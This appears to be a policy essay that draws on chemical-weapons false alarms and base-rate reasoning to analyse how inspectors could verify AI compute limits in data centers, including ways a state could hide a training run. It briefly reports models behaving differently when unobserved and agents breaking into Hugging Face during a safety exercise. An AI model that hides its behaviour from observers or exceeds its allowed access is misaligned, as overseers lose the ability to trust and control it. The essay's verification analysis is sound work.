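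Clarke and McCarthy admit that the suspicions were "somewhat inferential" and that public statements had been inconsistent, but call the information persuasive. John Gannon, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, was firmer. According to 911plus, he told an audience in November 1998 that "the evidence was solid" and fitted a pattern of bin Laden seeking chemical weapons. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, later testified in court, partly corroborating the claim that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum.

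That testimony might be true even if Al Shifa was not the place. UN inspectors had suspected for months that Iraq had moved some of its chemical weapons work to Sudan, but they were interested in a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). They lacked the firm evidence they needed to demand access. Gutman reports that the State Department's own intelligence bureau strongly doubted the case against Al Shifa.

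Defenders and critics also disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. In a reply to critics, The New York Review of Books (2002) describes the Al Shifa strike as an attempt to prevent a possible attack on Americans with a weapon of mass destruction. If officials thought that VX might soon reach bin Laden, they could reasonably act on evidence that would not convince a court, much as governments stopped chemical sales on suspicion in the 1980s. But canceling a sale is reversible and does much less harm than destroying a factory that supplied much of Sudan's medicine.

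There is strong evidence that Al Shifa made medicines. That alone doesn't rule out weapons work, since Libya made mustard gas behind a wall in a drug factory. But the only physical evidence of weapons work at Al Shifa is one sample that was never independently tested. It was taken outside the fence, and the chemical reported in it should have disappeared within days. The accusation is unproven and was probably a false alarm.

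### Two accusations against Libya

Abu Kammash, on the Libyan coast, shows that a false alarm can last for years without a missile strike or samples. Zanders writes that West Germany's BND had long doubted its assessment of the site, which was more than five years old, before withdrawing it on 13 October 1988. One week later, the BND gave Chancellor Kohl his first summary of the intelligence on Rabta. A minister who knew of the withdrawal could reasonably have asked why the Rabta intelligence was more reliable.

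The BND eventually had the building plans for Rabta, which are much better evidence than knowing that German firms had delivered equipment to a chemical site. Later events also support the withdrawal of the allegation about Abu Kammash, because the only production plant Libya declared in 2004 was at Rabta. That declaration was incomplete, since hidden shells came to light in 2011, so it doesn't completely rule out a weapons plant at Abu Kammash. Still, a factory that Western intelligence had already named would have been harder to hide than some shells.

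Zanders thinks states and independent investigators could not establish beyond any doubt whether a country was arming or pursuing legitimate trade. The Reagan administration accused 20 to 30 countries of possessing chemical weapons while it was seeking support for new American ones. Smaller countries, which had no satellites of their own, depended on such claims, and Zanders worries that their skepticism could lead them to ignore a true accusation.

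The suspicion about Tarhuna, a town southeast of Tripoli, was more specific and better supported. US intelligence agencies had concluded by early 1993 that Libya was building an underground poison gas plant in a hillside there, disguised as part of a water project, and expected it to start up later that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Reportedly Building Another Chemical Weapons Plant*. Three years later it had still not opened. In February 1996 CIA director John Deutch called it the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress there was "clear evidence" of its purpose, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007). Defense Secretary William Perry would not rule out force.

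Libya really was building a huge pipeline system, the Great Man-Made River, to carry water from its southern desert to the coast. At various times it described the tunnels as part of that system, the site as a place to train the system's workers, or the whole complex as a petrochemical plant. The water project would explain the tunneling machines that Libya bought through a Thai middleman, but the changing descriptions make that explanation less credible.

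The purchases were more suspicious than the tunnels. NTI reports that a Libyan state company ordered two chemical production plants and an ingredient for a nerve agent from a British group, through the group's Malaysian subsidiary. A water project would have no use for that ingredient. Libya also bought reactors with a corrosion-resistant lining and an advanced air-purification system. These orders were evidence of what Libya wanted to make, but analysts also took them as evidence of where it would make it.

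In late 1996 a Western analyst said that work at the site had stopped, and a diplomat in Cairo said it had little security. Both would normally count against the accusation, but US officials remained worried because of Qaddafi's record of deception, and some analysts suspected that Libya was moving equipment at night. In February 1997 Israeli sources said that work had resumed and that Libya was installing chemical equipment. By December the State Department said that construction had stopped.

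When Libya opened its weapons programs, American and British officials apparently found no such plant, and Libya declared none. Press reports had predicted that Tarhuna would produce more than 2,500 tons of mustard gas, over 100 times the stock Libya turned out to have. However, Donald Mahley, the American who led the disarmament visits, reported that Libya had imported equipment for a second production facility, which was still in its shipping crates. The equipment may have been meant for Tarhuna. But Libya apparently also declared two production lines at Rabta, so it may have been for the second of those. The purchase date might have settled the question, but Mahley did not give it.

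Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, suggests that Tarhuna may have been a false alarm, or Type I error. The site did exist, and he found it in commercial satellite pictures. I think Libya probably did intend to build a second plant, perhaps in those tunnels, but the United States had no good basis for talking as if the plant were nearly finished. Because the United States never bombed Tarhuna, the site was still there to examine in 2004.

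### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms are hard to avoid partly because weapons plants are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 5,000 chemical and biological plants and that five of them do prohibited work. Analysts have a set of signs that flags 90% of the guilty plants and only 2% of the innocent ones, which is better than most of the signs in this history. On average it flags 4.5 guilty plants and about 100 innocent ones (2% of 4,995), so only about 4% of the flagged plants are guilty.

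A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent. This means that an innocent plant flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other innocent plant to be flagged by the second, and the same holds for guilty plants. Each positive result then multiplies the odds of guilt by 45, which is 90% divided by 2%. The odds start at 1 to 999, then rise to about 1 to 22 after the first positive result and about 2 to 1 after the second.

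| Stage | Guilty plants | Innocent plants | Share that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 4.5 | 99.9 | about 4% |
| Flagged by both checks, if independent | 4.05 | 2.0 | about 67% |
| Flagged by both, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 4.05 | 50 | about 7.5% |

The last row changes only one assumption. The second check still catches 90% of the remaining guilty plants, but it also wrongly flags half of the innocent plants that the first check flagged. The share of guilty plants among those flagged then rises only from about 4% to about 7.5%. An analyst who believed the checks were independent would report odds of two to one in favor of guilt, when the real odds were about 12 to 1 against.

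Real signs usually resemble the last row more than the one above it. An innocent plant tends to set off several alarms for the same reason. A maker of very toxic pesticides needs strong air filters, sealed pumps and corrosion-resistant pipes, so an analyst who finds all three has learned little more than that the plant handles dangerous chemicals. Similarly, fear of another air raid may explain both the missiles and the secrecy at Rabta.

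Signs can also share a source. An informant's mistake may reach several governments through their intelligence services and come back looking like confirmation. Hart and Kile found that American assessments of Libya often used identical or very similar wording from year to year, so a reader who counted five annual reports as five pieces of evidence might really have had one. Two of the links in the case against Al Shifa, to the military corporation and to Iraq, depended on the same spoonful of soil. (The operative may have taken more, but one sample is one sample.)

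Checks are more independent when they use different methods and their errors have different causes. At Kalaye Electric, a leaking valve could have explained the missing gas and contaminated imports could have explained the particles on the walls, but neither could have explained both. The two counts of growth medium that helped expose Al Hakam were independent in much the same way.

Analysts seldom screen every plant in a region, and a credible tip about one site can raise the starting odds that it is a weapons plant well above 1 to 999. But they risk counting the tip twice, first to choose the site and again as evidence when the site looks suspicious.

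### Iraq in 2002

By 2002 few analysts doubted that Iraq was guilty, so they did not worry about a low base rate. Iraq had used chemical weapons, concealed a large nuclear program before the Gulf War and passed off an anthrax plant as a feed factory. In October the CIA said publicly in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) that Iraq had renewed production of chemical agents and expanded its chemical and biological infrastructure "under the cover of civilian production." The agency's best examples of this dual-use expansion were chlorine and phenol plants at Fallujah II, a site that had made chemical weapons precursors before the Gulf War.

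The CIA's argument about chlorine resembled a material balance. Since 1997 Iraq had imported 15 million kg of chlorine under a UN program, used 10 million kg and still had 5 million kg in stock. Iraq also had three other chlorine plants with much greater capacity for civilian production. The CIA suggested that Iraq, with so much to spare, must have used some of the chlorine it made itself for weapons or similar work.

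But the imported chlorine was all accounted for, since 10 million and 5 million add up to 15 million. The supposedly missing chlorine was Iraq's own, and the paper gave neither the amount Iraq had made nor the amount it still held. Iraq might have kept a reserve for water treatment in case imports stopped, or its plants might have run well below capacity. Unlike UNSCOM, which had figures for growth medium, the agency had only a surplus and a suspicious site.

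The accusation was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons and no credible signs that Iraq had resumed producing them after 1991. It also found no biological stockpiles, no mobile biological plants and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program. The US intelligence commission that had examined the estimates on Libya concluded in its chapter on Iraq that the main assessments of October 2002 "were all wrong."

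The commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq had weapons, and it noted that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy them. But it blamed analysts for becoming so sure of their suspicion that they required proof that Iraq did not have weapons and began to treat contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment.

The clearest case was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most American agencies thought were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts knew this but called Iraq's explanation a cover story. The commission said they had built a theory that could hardly be disproved. After the war, investigators concluded that Iraq's efforts to make 81-millimeter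 rockets best explained the tubes.

An analyst could have tested the claim that the tubes were for rockets the way Iran's explanation for the uranium particles was tested. If the claim was false, the tubes should have suited centrifuges better than rockets, and they did not. A false civilian or conventional explanation usually fails to account for something, such as the missing growth medium in Iraq or the containment around a machine in Leningrad said to be for grinding salt. An explanation that accounts for everything may still be a very good cover story, but at some point it is more likely to be true.

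The problem of shared sources was extreme in the biological case. Nearly all the information on mobile weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his story agreed with what they already believed, and that intelligence leaders did not pass on doubts about him before the war. The president's daily intelligence briefings also gave the impression of growing confirmation because they carried report after report on the same subject, even when all of them came from the same source.

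Iraq's history made its denials hard to believe even when they were true. It had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not document the destruction, so in 2002 it had little evidence to offer a government that demanded proof.

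## Why a commercial data center could serve as the same kind of cover

Libya's chemists, Iraq's microbiologists and Iran's centrifuge engineers all worked with physical material, and inspectors eventually found some of it. But a data center takes in electricity and data and puts out data and heat.

The biggest data centers hold many thousands of AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Specialists call this work compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation that produces them. For weeks or months, the chips process huge amounts of text, repeatedly measuring how badly the model predicts it and slightly adjusting the numbers. Inference is the computation that uses the finished model, for instance to answer a typed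 question.

A data center can use the same advanced chips to train new AI models and to answer customers' questions. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday names the Stargate site in Texas, where OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra, as an example of a data center full of chips that can train new models.

Governments could restrict this work by limiting training runs above a certain size, because the largest runs tend to produce the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous. They could also forbid particular uses, such as letting a model launch a military strike.

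### The rules in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The presumption brings extra duties but doesn't forbid the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the act and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, as policies focused on the size of training runs. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which countries began signing in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

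The United States and China held a first round of talks on AI in September, led by Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive rules. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, but neither appears to have published a result by early December.

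Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, came closer to a rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement includes this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits (the Czech news site Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

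A broader agreement seems some way off. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also reportedly said that he and Xi both want regulations. Several governments, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, support a French-led declaration that promises early warning of serious incidents. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that the declaration is not binding.

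The stricter rules exist only as proposals. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a model agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let others monitor it. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train advanced models for perhaps ten years and instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

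The closest binding rules are American export controls, which govern who may use advanced chips, regardless of what they compute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to such chips in overseas data centers, where they can rent computing power. A company that these controls shut out already has a reason to operate under someone else's name. According to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), a Singaporean data center operator, Megaspeed, is suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

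### Why the cover would fit

A wall separated the mustard gas line from the drug hall at Rabta, but a data center needs no such wall. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector walking past the racks would see the same machines whatever they were computing.

Changing a data center's use doesn't require rebuilding it either. A multipurpose chemical plant might need weeks or months to switch to nerve agents, but a data center's staff mostly have to load different software. This won't work at every site, because the thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange results over very fast links, which a site built only for inference may not have. Scher and Thiergart would exempt sites that plainly can't support a large run. But any big cluster with fast links could turn to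 prohibited work at short notice, much like the Soviet plants that were kept ready for war. Since nearly every big cluster could do this, the ability is no evidence that anyone plans to.

Many data centers also rent chips to a large number of customers. The operator knows who pays and for how many chips, but usually not what the customer is computing. It can therefore be unaware of a weapons project and act in good faith, like the firm that thought it was selling Libya machine tools for a desalination plant. Real customers don't prove that the whole site is civilian, because each can vouch only for its own share, like the Egyptian drug company at Rabta. And when the chips are in one country, their owner in a second and the customer in a third, there may be no single government that holds all the records, as happened with Pharma 150.

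A data center operator also has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Daley writes that a monitor checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could reveal which sites do national security work and how a leading company organizes its most valuable process. An AI company would have at least as much to protect as Pfizer did when it resisted Russian visitors in 1994, so its refusal would be just as poor an indicator of illicit work.

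Daley thinks this problem reinforces itself. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves them less sure that it is complying. They then ask for more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can spot a prohibited run in the data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from it.

Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe to explain why some weapons are easier to monitor than others. A ballistic missile silo is large, fixed in place and unlike anything civilian, whereas a fermenter could as easily belong to a brewery as to a weapons plant. He puts a cluster of AI chips somewhere between the two, because it is as conspicuous as heavy industry but as hard to interpret as a fermenter.

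The lawful AI industry provides the best cover for a secret project. Al Hakam's animal feed business hardly explained its fermenters, but an AI company with 100,000 busy chips looks much like its competitors, because inference for paying customers takes that much computing. Training is common too. Alibaba told investors that it was training the next generation of its main model, Qwen, on its own chips, according to Anews. Proving that a site was training a model would show only that it was doing what many companies do openly. As with chemical plants, the more innocent sites there are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

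### Why it would fit less well

AI chips are much harder to buy unnoticed than pipes and pumps were in the 1980s. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the group behind the hardwired pause, explains why. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German firm for its mirrors. Libya could spread its orders among dozens of ordinary suppliers, most of which saw only one item, but the firms in the chip supply chain are few and know what they are making.

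Smuggling weakens that advantage, and Chinese chip production will too. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is reportedly training its next models on chips from Huawei. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but the more it makes for itself, the fewer of its chips will appear in foreign sales records. In 2002, UNSCOM's veterans had the same worry about Iraqi growth medium.

Power is another constraint. Mint estimates that going significantly beyond Astra's scale would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 200,000 of them would draw 300 megawatts, nearly a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that size needs power lines, cooling equipment and land. In Canada and the United States, many people living near proposed data centers have opposed them, partly over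 noise and demand for water and electricity.

But these signs mostly help inspectors find a hidden site, and are less useful for working out what a disguised one is doing. Satellites photographed Rabta for years, and the argument was about what went on inside. A power bill can show that a site is running many chips, but it can't easily show whether they are training a model or serving customers. Visibility helps inspectors most if a rule requires states to declare every large site, because an undeclared one would then be a violation whatever it was doing.

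A cover may also prove unnecessary, since companies now advertise their largest training runs. But there can be reasons to hide even without a treaty. Libya claimed Rabta made medicines when no treaty banned producing chemical weapons, and an AI developer might want to get around export controls or avoid alarming a rival. Daley thinks an agreement between rivals to warn each other of large runs is most plausible while neither side expects a small lead to become lasting. A government that did expect this would have a strong reason to hide its best work.

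### Sarin and the chip cluster

People who compare AI with chemical weapons often say that AI will be harder to inspect. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put it this way: "Sarin has no civilian use; a GPU cluster trains medical models and cyberweapons." (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.)

This compares a product with a piece of equipment. The chemical equivalent of a chip cluster is a reactor vessel like those in Rabta's drug hall, where the plant also made an ingredient for mustard gas. Those vessels were about as ambiguous in the 1980s as a cluster is now.

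The equivalent of sarin is the finished model, which is harder to detect. A chemist can identify sarin in a pipe, and its breakdown products can last for years in soil. A model is a file that its owner can copy or move elsewhere, and training it leaves no residue on the chips for a swab to pick up. Even an inspector who obtained the file would have trouble interpreting it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that a civilian model and a military one can look the same, and that nothing in a model's code or numbers shows from outside whether it would escalate a conflict. Arms inspectors had an easier job when a treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, because they could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons.

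An inspector can also run a model and see what it does. This works better for testing abilities than intentions. A model that helps write a cyberattack is clearly able to do so, but a failure to help is weaker evidence, because researchers have found models that behave differently once they are no longer observed. Inspectors would also need expertise that is expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

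A clearly identifiable product has mattered less in practice than the comparison with sarin suggests. Iraq's story about Al Hakam failed because it could not account for growth medium, and the middlemen's papers convinced the Germans about Rabta. Neither case required a sample of the agent. The lack of an identifiable product matters more at the next stage, when inspectors strongly suspect a site and need evidence that can settle the question.

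### Limits on purpose and limits on quantity

An AI treaty modeled on the chemical weapons treaty's general purpose criterion might forbid training a model for cyberattacks but allow the same work for medicine, which would leave a lot of room for a cover. A state accused of making nerve agent with its pesticide equipment can be asked to show the pesticide, but a general-purpose model may actually have both uses. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise. OpenAI's models are commercial products, so a developer of a similar model could truthfully say it had not made the model for hacking.

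Rules about how AI is used are also hard to check in a data center because much of the use happens elsewhere. If Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI became a treaty, an inspector in a data center could not see whether an officer had approved a strike. The two governments also haven't settled whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve a whole operation at once. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that checking rules on AI in data centers could be possible within a few years of serious effort, but they think detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

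A limit on quantity gives an inspector something to calculate. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day

Such a cluster would pass a limit of 10^26 FLOP on the 29th day. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can work out whether a violation was possible without knowing the owner's plans. However, the chips could have done just as many operations running inference for the month. The owner's cover story would then be that the work was inference, and the inspector would have to test it. This is a much narrower question than what a model is for, because whether chips were training a model is a fact about the computation. The evidence would be in the machines and their records, even if no document described anyone's intentions.

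Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how much compute goes to each purpose and that outside auditors check the reports. His example categories are AI research, safety research and inference for customers. He argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise break the limit using unmonitored compute. Auditors could check the customer category against actual customers. It would be harder to check whether research is correctly classified as safety research or other AI research, because the same experiment can serve both purposes and the company would write the description.

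A quantity limit becomes less effective as AI advances, even though inspectors could still confirm that everyone was complying with it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures largely still work, whereas AI changes on cycles of six to 24 months. As training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same amount of compute, so a run within the limit may produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that models can also gain abilities by using more compute at inference, with no new training run.

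Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits in November that would avoid this problem by measuring the model itself. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to pass a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he didn't say what the first level should be. More efficient training could not get around such a limit, but someone has to hand over the model for testing, so the limit would not help find a model that its owner hasn't declared.

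The hardwired pause would do the most to remove the ambiguity. If chipmakers produced only inference chips and older training chips wore out, a large cluster of training chips would itself be suspicious, as an undeclared enrichment plant is under the nuclear treaty. But the older chips would remain in use for years, and neither the United States nor China has been willing to slow AI through regulation.

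The chemical treaty doesn't rely on purpose alone, and an AI agreement wouldn't have to either. It could require training runs above a compute threshold to be declared and ban certain purposes at any scale. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of catching a large undeclared run, but much less chance of proving that someone had trained a smaller model for a forbidden purpose.

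## Which of the old indicators work on a data center

No inspectorate has ever checked an AI training run under an international agreement, so the evidence on how the old indicators would work at a data center consists of proposals and a few experiments. Scher and Thiergart wrote one of the main proposals, and Harack and colleagues wrote another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and cites a precedent for each. The most detailed analysis is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organization. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for it, but RAND released it before any formal peer review.

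Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks: that the declared computing took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that the state has no large undeclared cluster. A violator has to get past only one of these checks, so together they are roughly as strong as the weakest. Evidence from purchases and the site helps mainly to find undeclared clusters, a material balance helps mainly to find undeclared work on declared chips, and samples help mainly to catch false declarations. Insiders can help with all four checks.

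| Old indicator | Counterpart at a data center | Readiness | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Chip sales, customs records, chip identifiers | Usable now, but remote location checks need more secure chips | What the chips compute |
| The site | Power, heat, satellite pictures, links between chips | Mostly usable now | Whether a well-connected cluster is training a model |
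| Design review | Checks of plans and rooms during construction | Nuclear inspectors already do it | Forbidden work on declared machines |
| Material balance | Compute accounting | Needs years of development | Runs smaller than the error |
| Samples | Re-running parts of the declared work | Limited experiments | Work that nobody declared |
| Insiders | Whistleblower offices and interviews | Usable now | Work that very few people know about |

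### Purchases: a ledger that starts at the factory

The middlemen's files were the best evidence about Rabta because they recorded the whole order. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent would be a ledger that starts at the factory. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because a developer may be able to spread a training run over many sites, while only a few firms make the chips. Inspectors would take a first count from owners' reports, site visits or factory output, then use cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors could begin at once if states let them in.

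Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting buyers of small quantities. If every chip carried a unique identifier, an inspector could compare the chips in a building with a sales list. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a U.S. State Department program that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

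Chips that are already in use are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023 alone. Customs records would help, but a dealer stocking up before new export controls would leave the same record as a violator. Wasil and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a sudden surge in chip imports far beyond the needs of a region's declared facilities "would indicate non-compliance."

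Wasil and colleagues suggest visiting the factories where a country makes its own chips and estimating their maximum output from the floor area and the number of machines that print circuits. States have accepted closer monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that, under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and for 13 years watched every truck that left. Chips are harder to recognize on a truck than missiles, so inspectors at a chip factory would need to see inside the boxes.

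Servers in several countries might also locate a chip by sending it a message and timing its reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km from that server, because nothing travels faster than light. The method reveals only a rough location, which might make it easier for owners to accept. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips don't protect the key well enough against a well-resourced state.

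Inspectors would also have to decide which chips to record in the ledger. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the proposal Scher and Thiergart wrote there notes a growing market for inference chips. These would probably train models inefficiently, if at all, but a determined state might still be able to use them for training. Inspectors could safely leave them out of the ledger only if their makers had designed them so that they cannot train models.

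The commission that reviewed the estimates on Libya warned against assuming that a state could use whatever it had bought. That warning applies less to chips than to centrifuge parts, because chips arrive finished, while Libya's engineers still had to assemble the parts and make them work. A complete ledger of chips would give inspectors a good idea of how much computing a state could do, but they would need other evidence to find out what the state was using it for.

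### The site: heat, power and fast links

Rabta's missiles and desert location had innocent explanations, and so would most of what a satellite picture can show of a data center. Wasil and colleagues think infrared pictures are especially promising because large numbers of chips give off a lot of heat. They also suggest estimating a site's computing from the electricity that reaches it, much as economists have used power consumption to question China's reported growth. They acknowledge that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

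Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures, public information and searches for hidden sites only as supplements. They think a determined state could get around each of these, or that none could complete any of the four checks. But they expect satellite pictures to make other evidence more likely, because a state that goes to great lengths to hide a site from satellites has to involve more contractors, any of whom might talk.

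Inspectors may find a better sign inside the building, just as worker protection would have been a better sign at Rabta. A large training run depends on fast links between its chips, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting those links. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text of answers but not the results that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to require only minor changes to existing technology.

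Slow links between chips would be better evidence of innocence than the missing air filters were at Al Hakam. Iraq could make anthrax without filters by putting its workers at risk, but accepting more risk doesn't speed up training on badly connected chips. The size of the delay depends on research, and developers are getting better at training across several sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that such training will lose very little efficiency. Fast links are much weaker evidence of guilt, since ordinary AI companies want them too.

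The pattern of power use might also help distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a state trying to mislead inspectors. It could work better if the owner briefly let inspectors see some code, so they could learn how much power each kind of work draws over time.

### Reviewing the building's design

IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant's plans with the building itself, partly during construction, to rule out hidden rooms or pipes. Such a check might have exposed the walled-off mustard gas line at Rabta. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centers, to prevent anyone from building in a room for undeclared chips. Inspectors could also look for unmetered generators and power cables, and check whether the cooling equipment matches the metered power.

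Design review is a familiar method, but it is less useful for buildings that already exist. Inspectors who arrive after construction have to rely more on drawings, which may have pages missing, as at Al Hakam. Design review also can't reveal forbidden work on declared machines, and Baker and colleagues rank it as a supplement too.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is a material balance for chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so a cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. Inspectors subtract the hours that the declared work needed, and the owner then has to show that the remaining unverified hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this a "non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying what chips do.

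Unlike growth medium, chip-hours can't be stored. Nobody can go back and count last year's idle chip-hours, so meters have to be in place while the chips are running. But an owner also can't save unused hours for a later run, so the number of chips limits what a site can do each day.

Counting chip-hours is fairly easy. Electricity meters on the servers would show when chips are active, and the industry already charges customers by the chip-hour. It's much harder to work out how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken. Baker and colleagues write that a chip may do from below 1% to about 90% of the operations it could do in theory, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the software is written. They describe three ways to deal with this.

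Inspectors could assume that the owner ran the declared work efficiently. They would divide the declared operations by the number a well-run chip does in an hour and treat any chip-hours beyond that total as unexplained. An honest but inefficient company would then appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a company technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from how much electricity the chips draw. But the energy per operation varies with the type of work and the temperature, so one reading may fit several different jobs. Inspectors could also learn the pattern of power and data traffic that each kind of job produces, and count only the hours that match a declared job. To do that, they would need to run or model the same work on similar chips, and nobody yet knows how hard these patterns are to imitate.

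Even with good meters, small differences will remain. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. They think methods based on outside sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a significant error. Their analysis covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it leaves out smaller forbidden projects, which might fit within the error.

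### An illustration: one training run in a year's accounts

Suppose the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, does useful work 35% of the time instead of 40%. It then does about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33 days instead of 29. Over a year the cluster does about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, of which the run would use 9%. If the inspectors' annual account has an error of 10%, they can't use it to rule out the run.

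In Iraq the gap was about 20 of the 42 tonnes of growth medium, or 48%, so a 10% error in the count would not have changed the conclusion. An annual compute account would leave inspectors with a problem closer to the one in UNSCOM's 1999 balance, where about 7% of declared imports were unexplained and inspectors couldn't say what had become of the medium.

Shorter accounting periods make the same run much more conspicuous:

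| Accounting period | Cluster's output (FLOP) | Share needed for the run | Amount a 10% error could hide (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 × 10^27 | 9% | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Quarter | 2.8 × 10^26 | 36% | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 9.1 × 10^25 | 110% | 9.1 × 10^24 |

With monthly accounts, a company that trained at full speed would have almost no other work to report for that month. To stay within the margin of error, it would have to spread the run over about 11 months. A violation would still be possible, but it would take about ten times as long and give inspectors many more chances to notice it.

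Inspectors could still detect a slow run by adding up the monthly results, as long as the errors were independent and so partly cancelled. The error in the annual total would then be about 3% (10% divided by the square root of 12), small enough to reveal a run that took 9%. But if the inspectors used the same wrong assumption every month, the error would stay at 10%.

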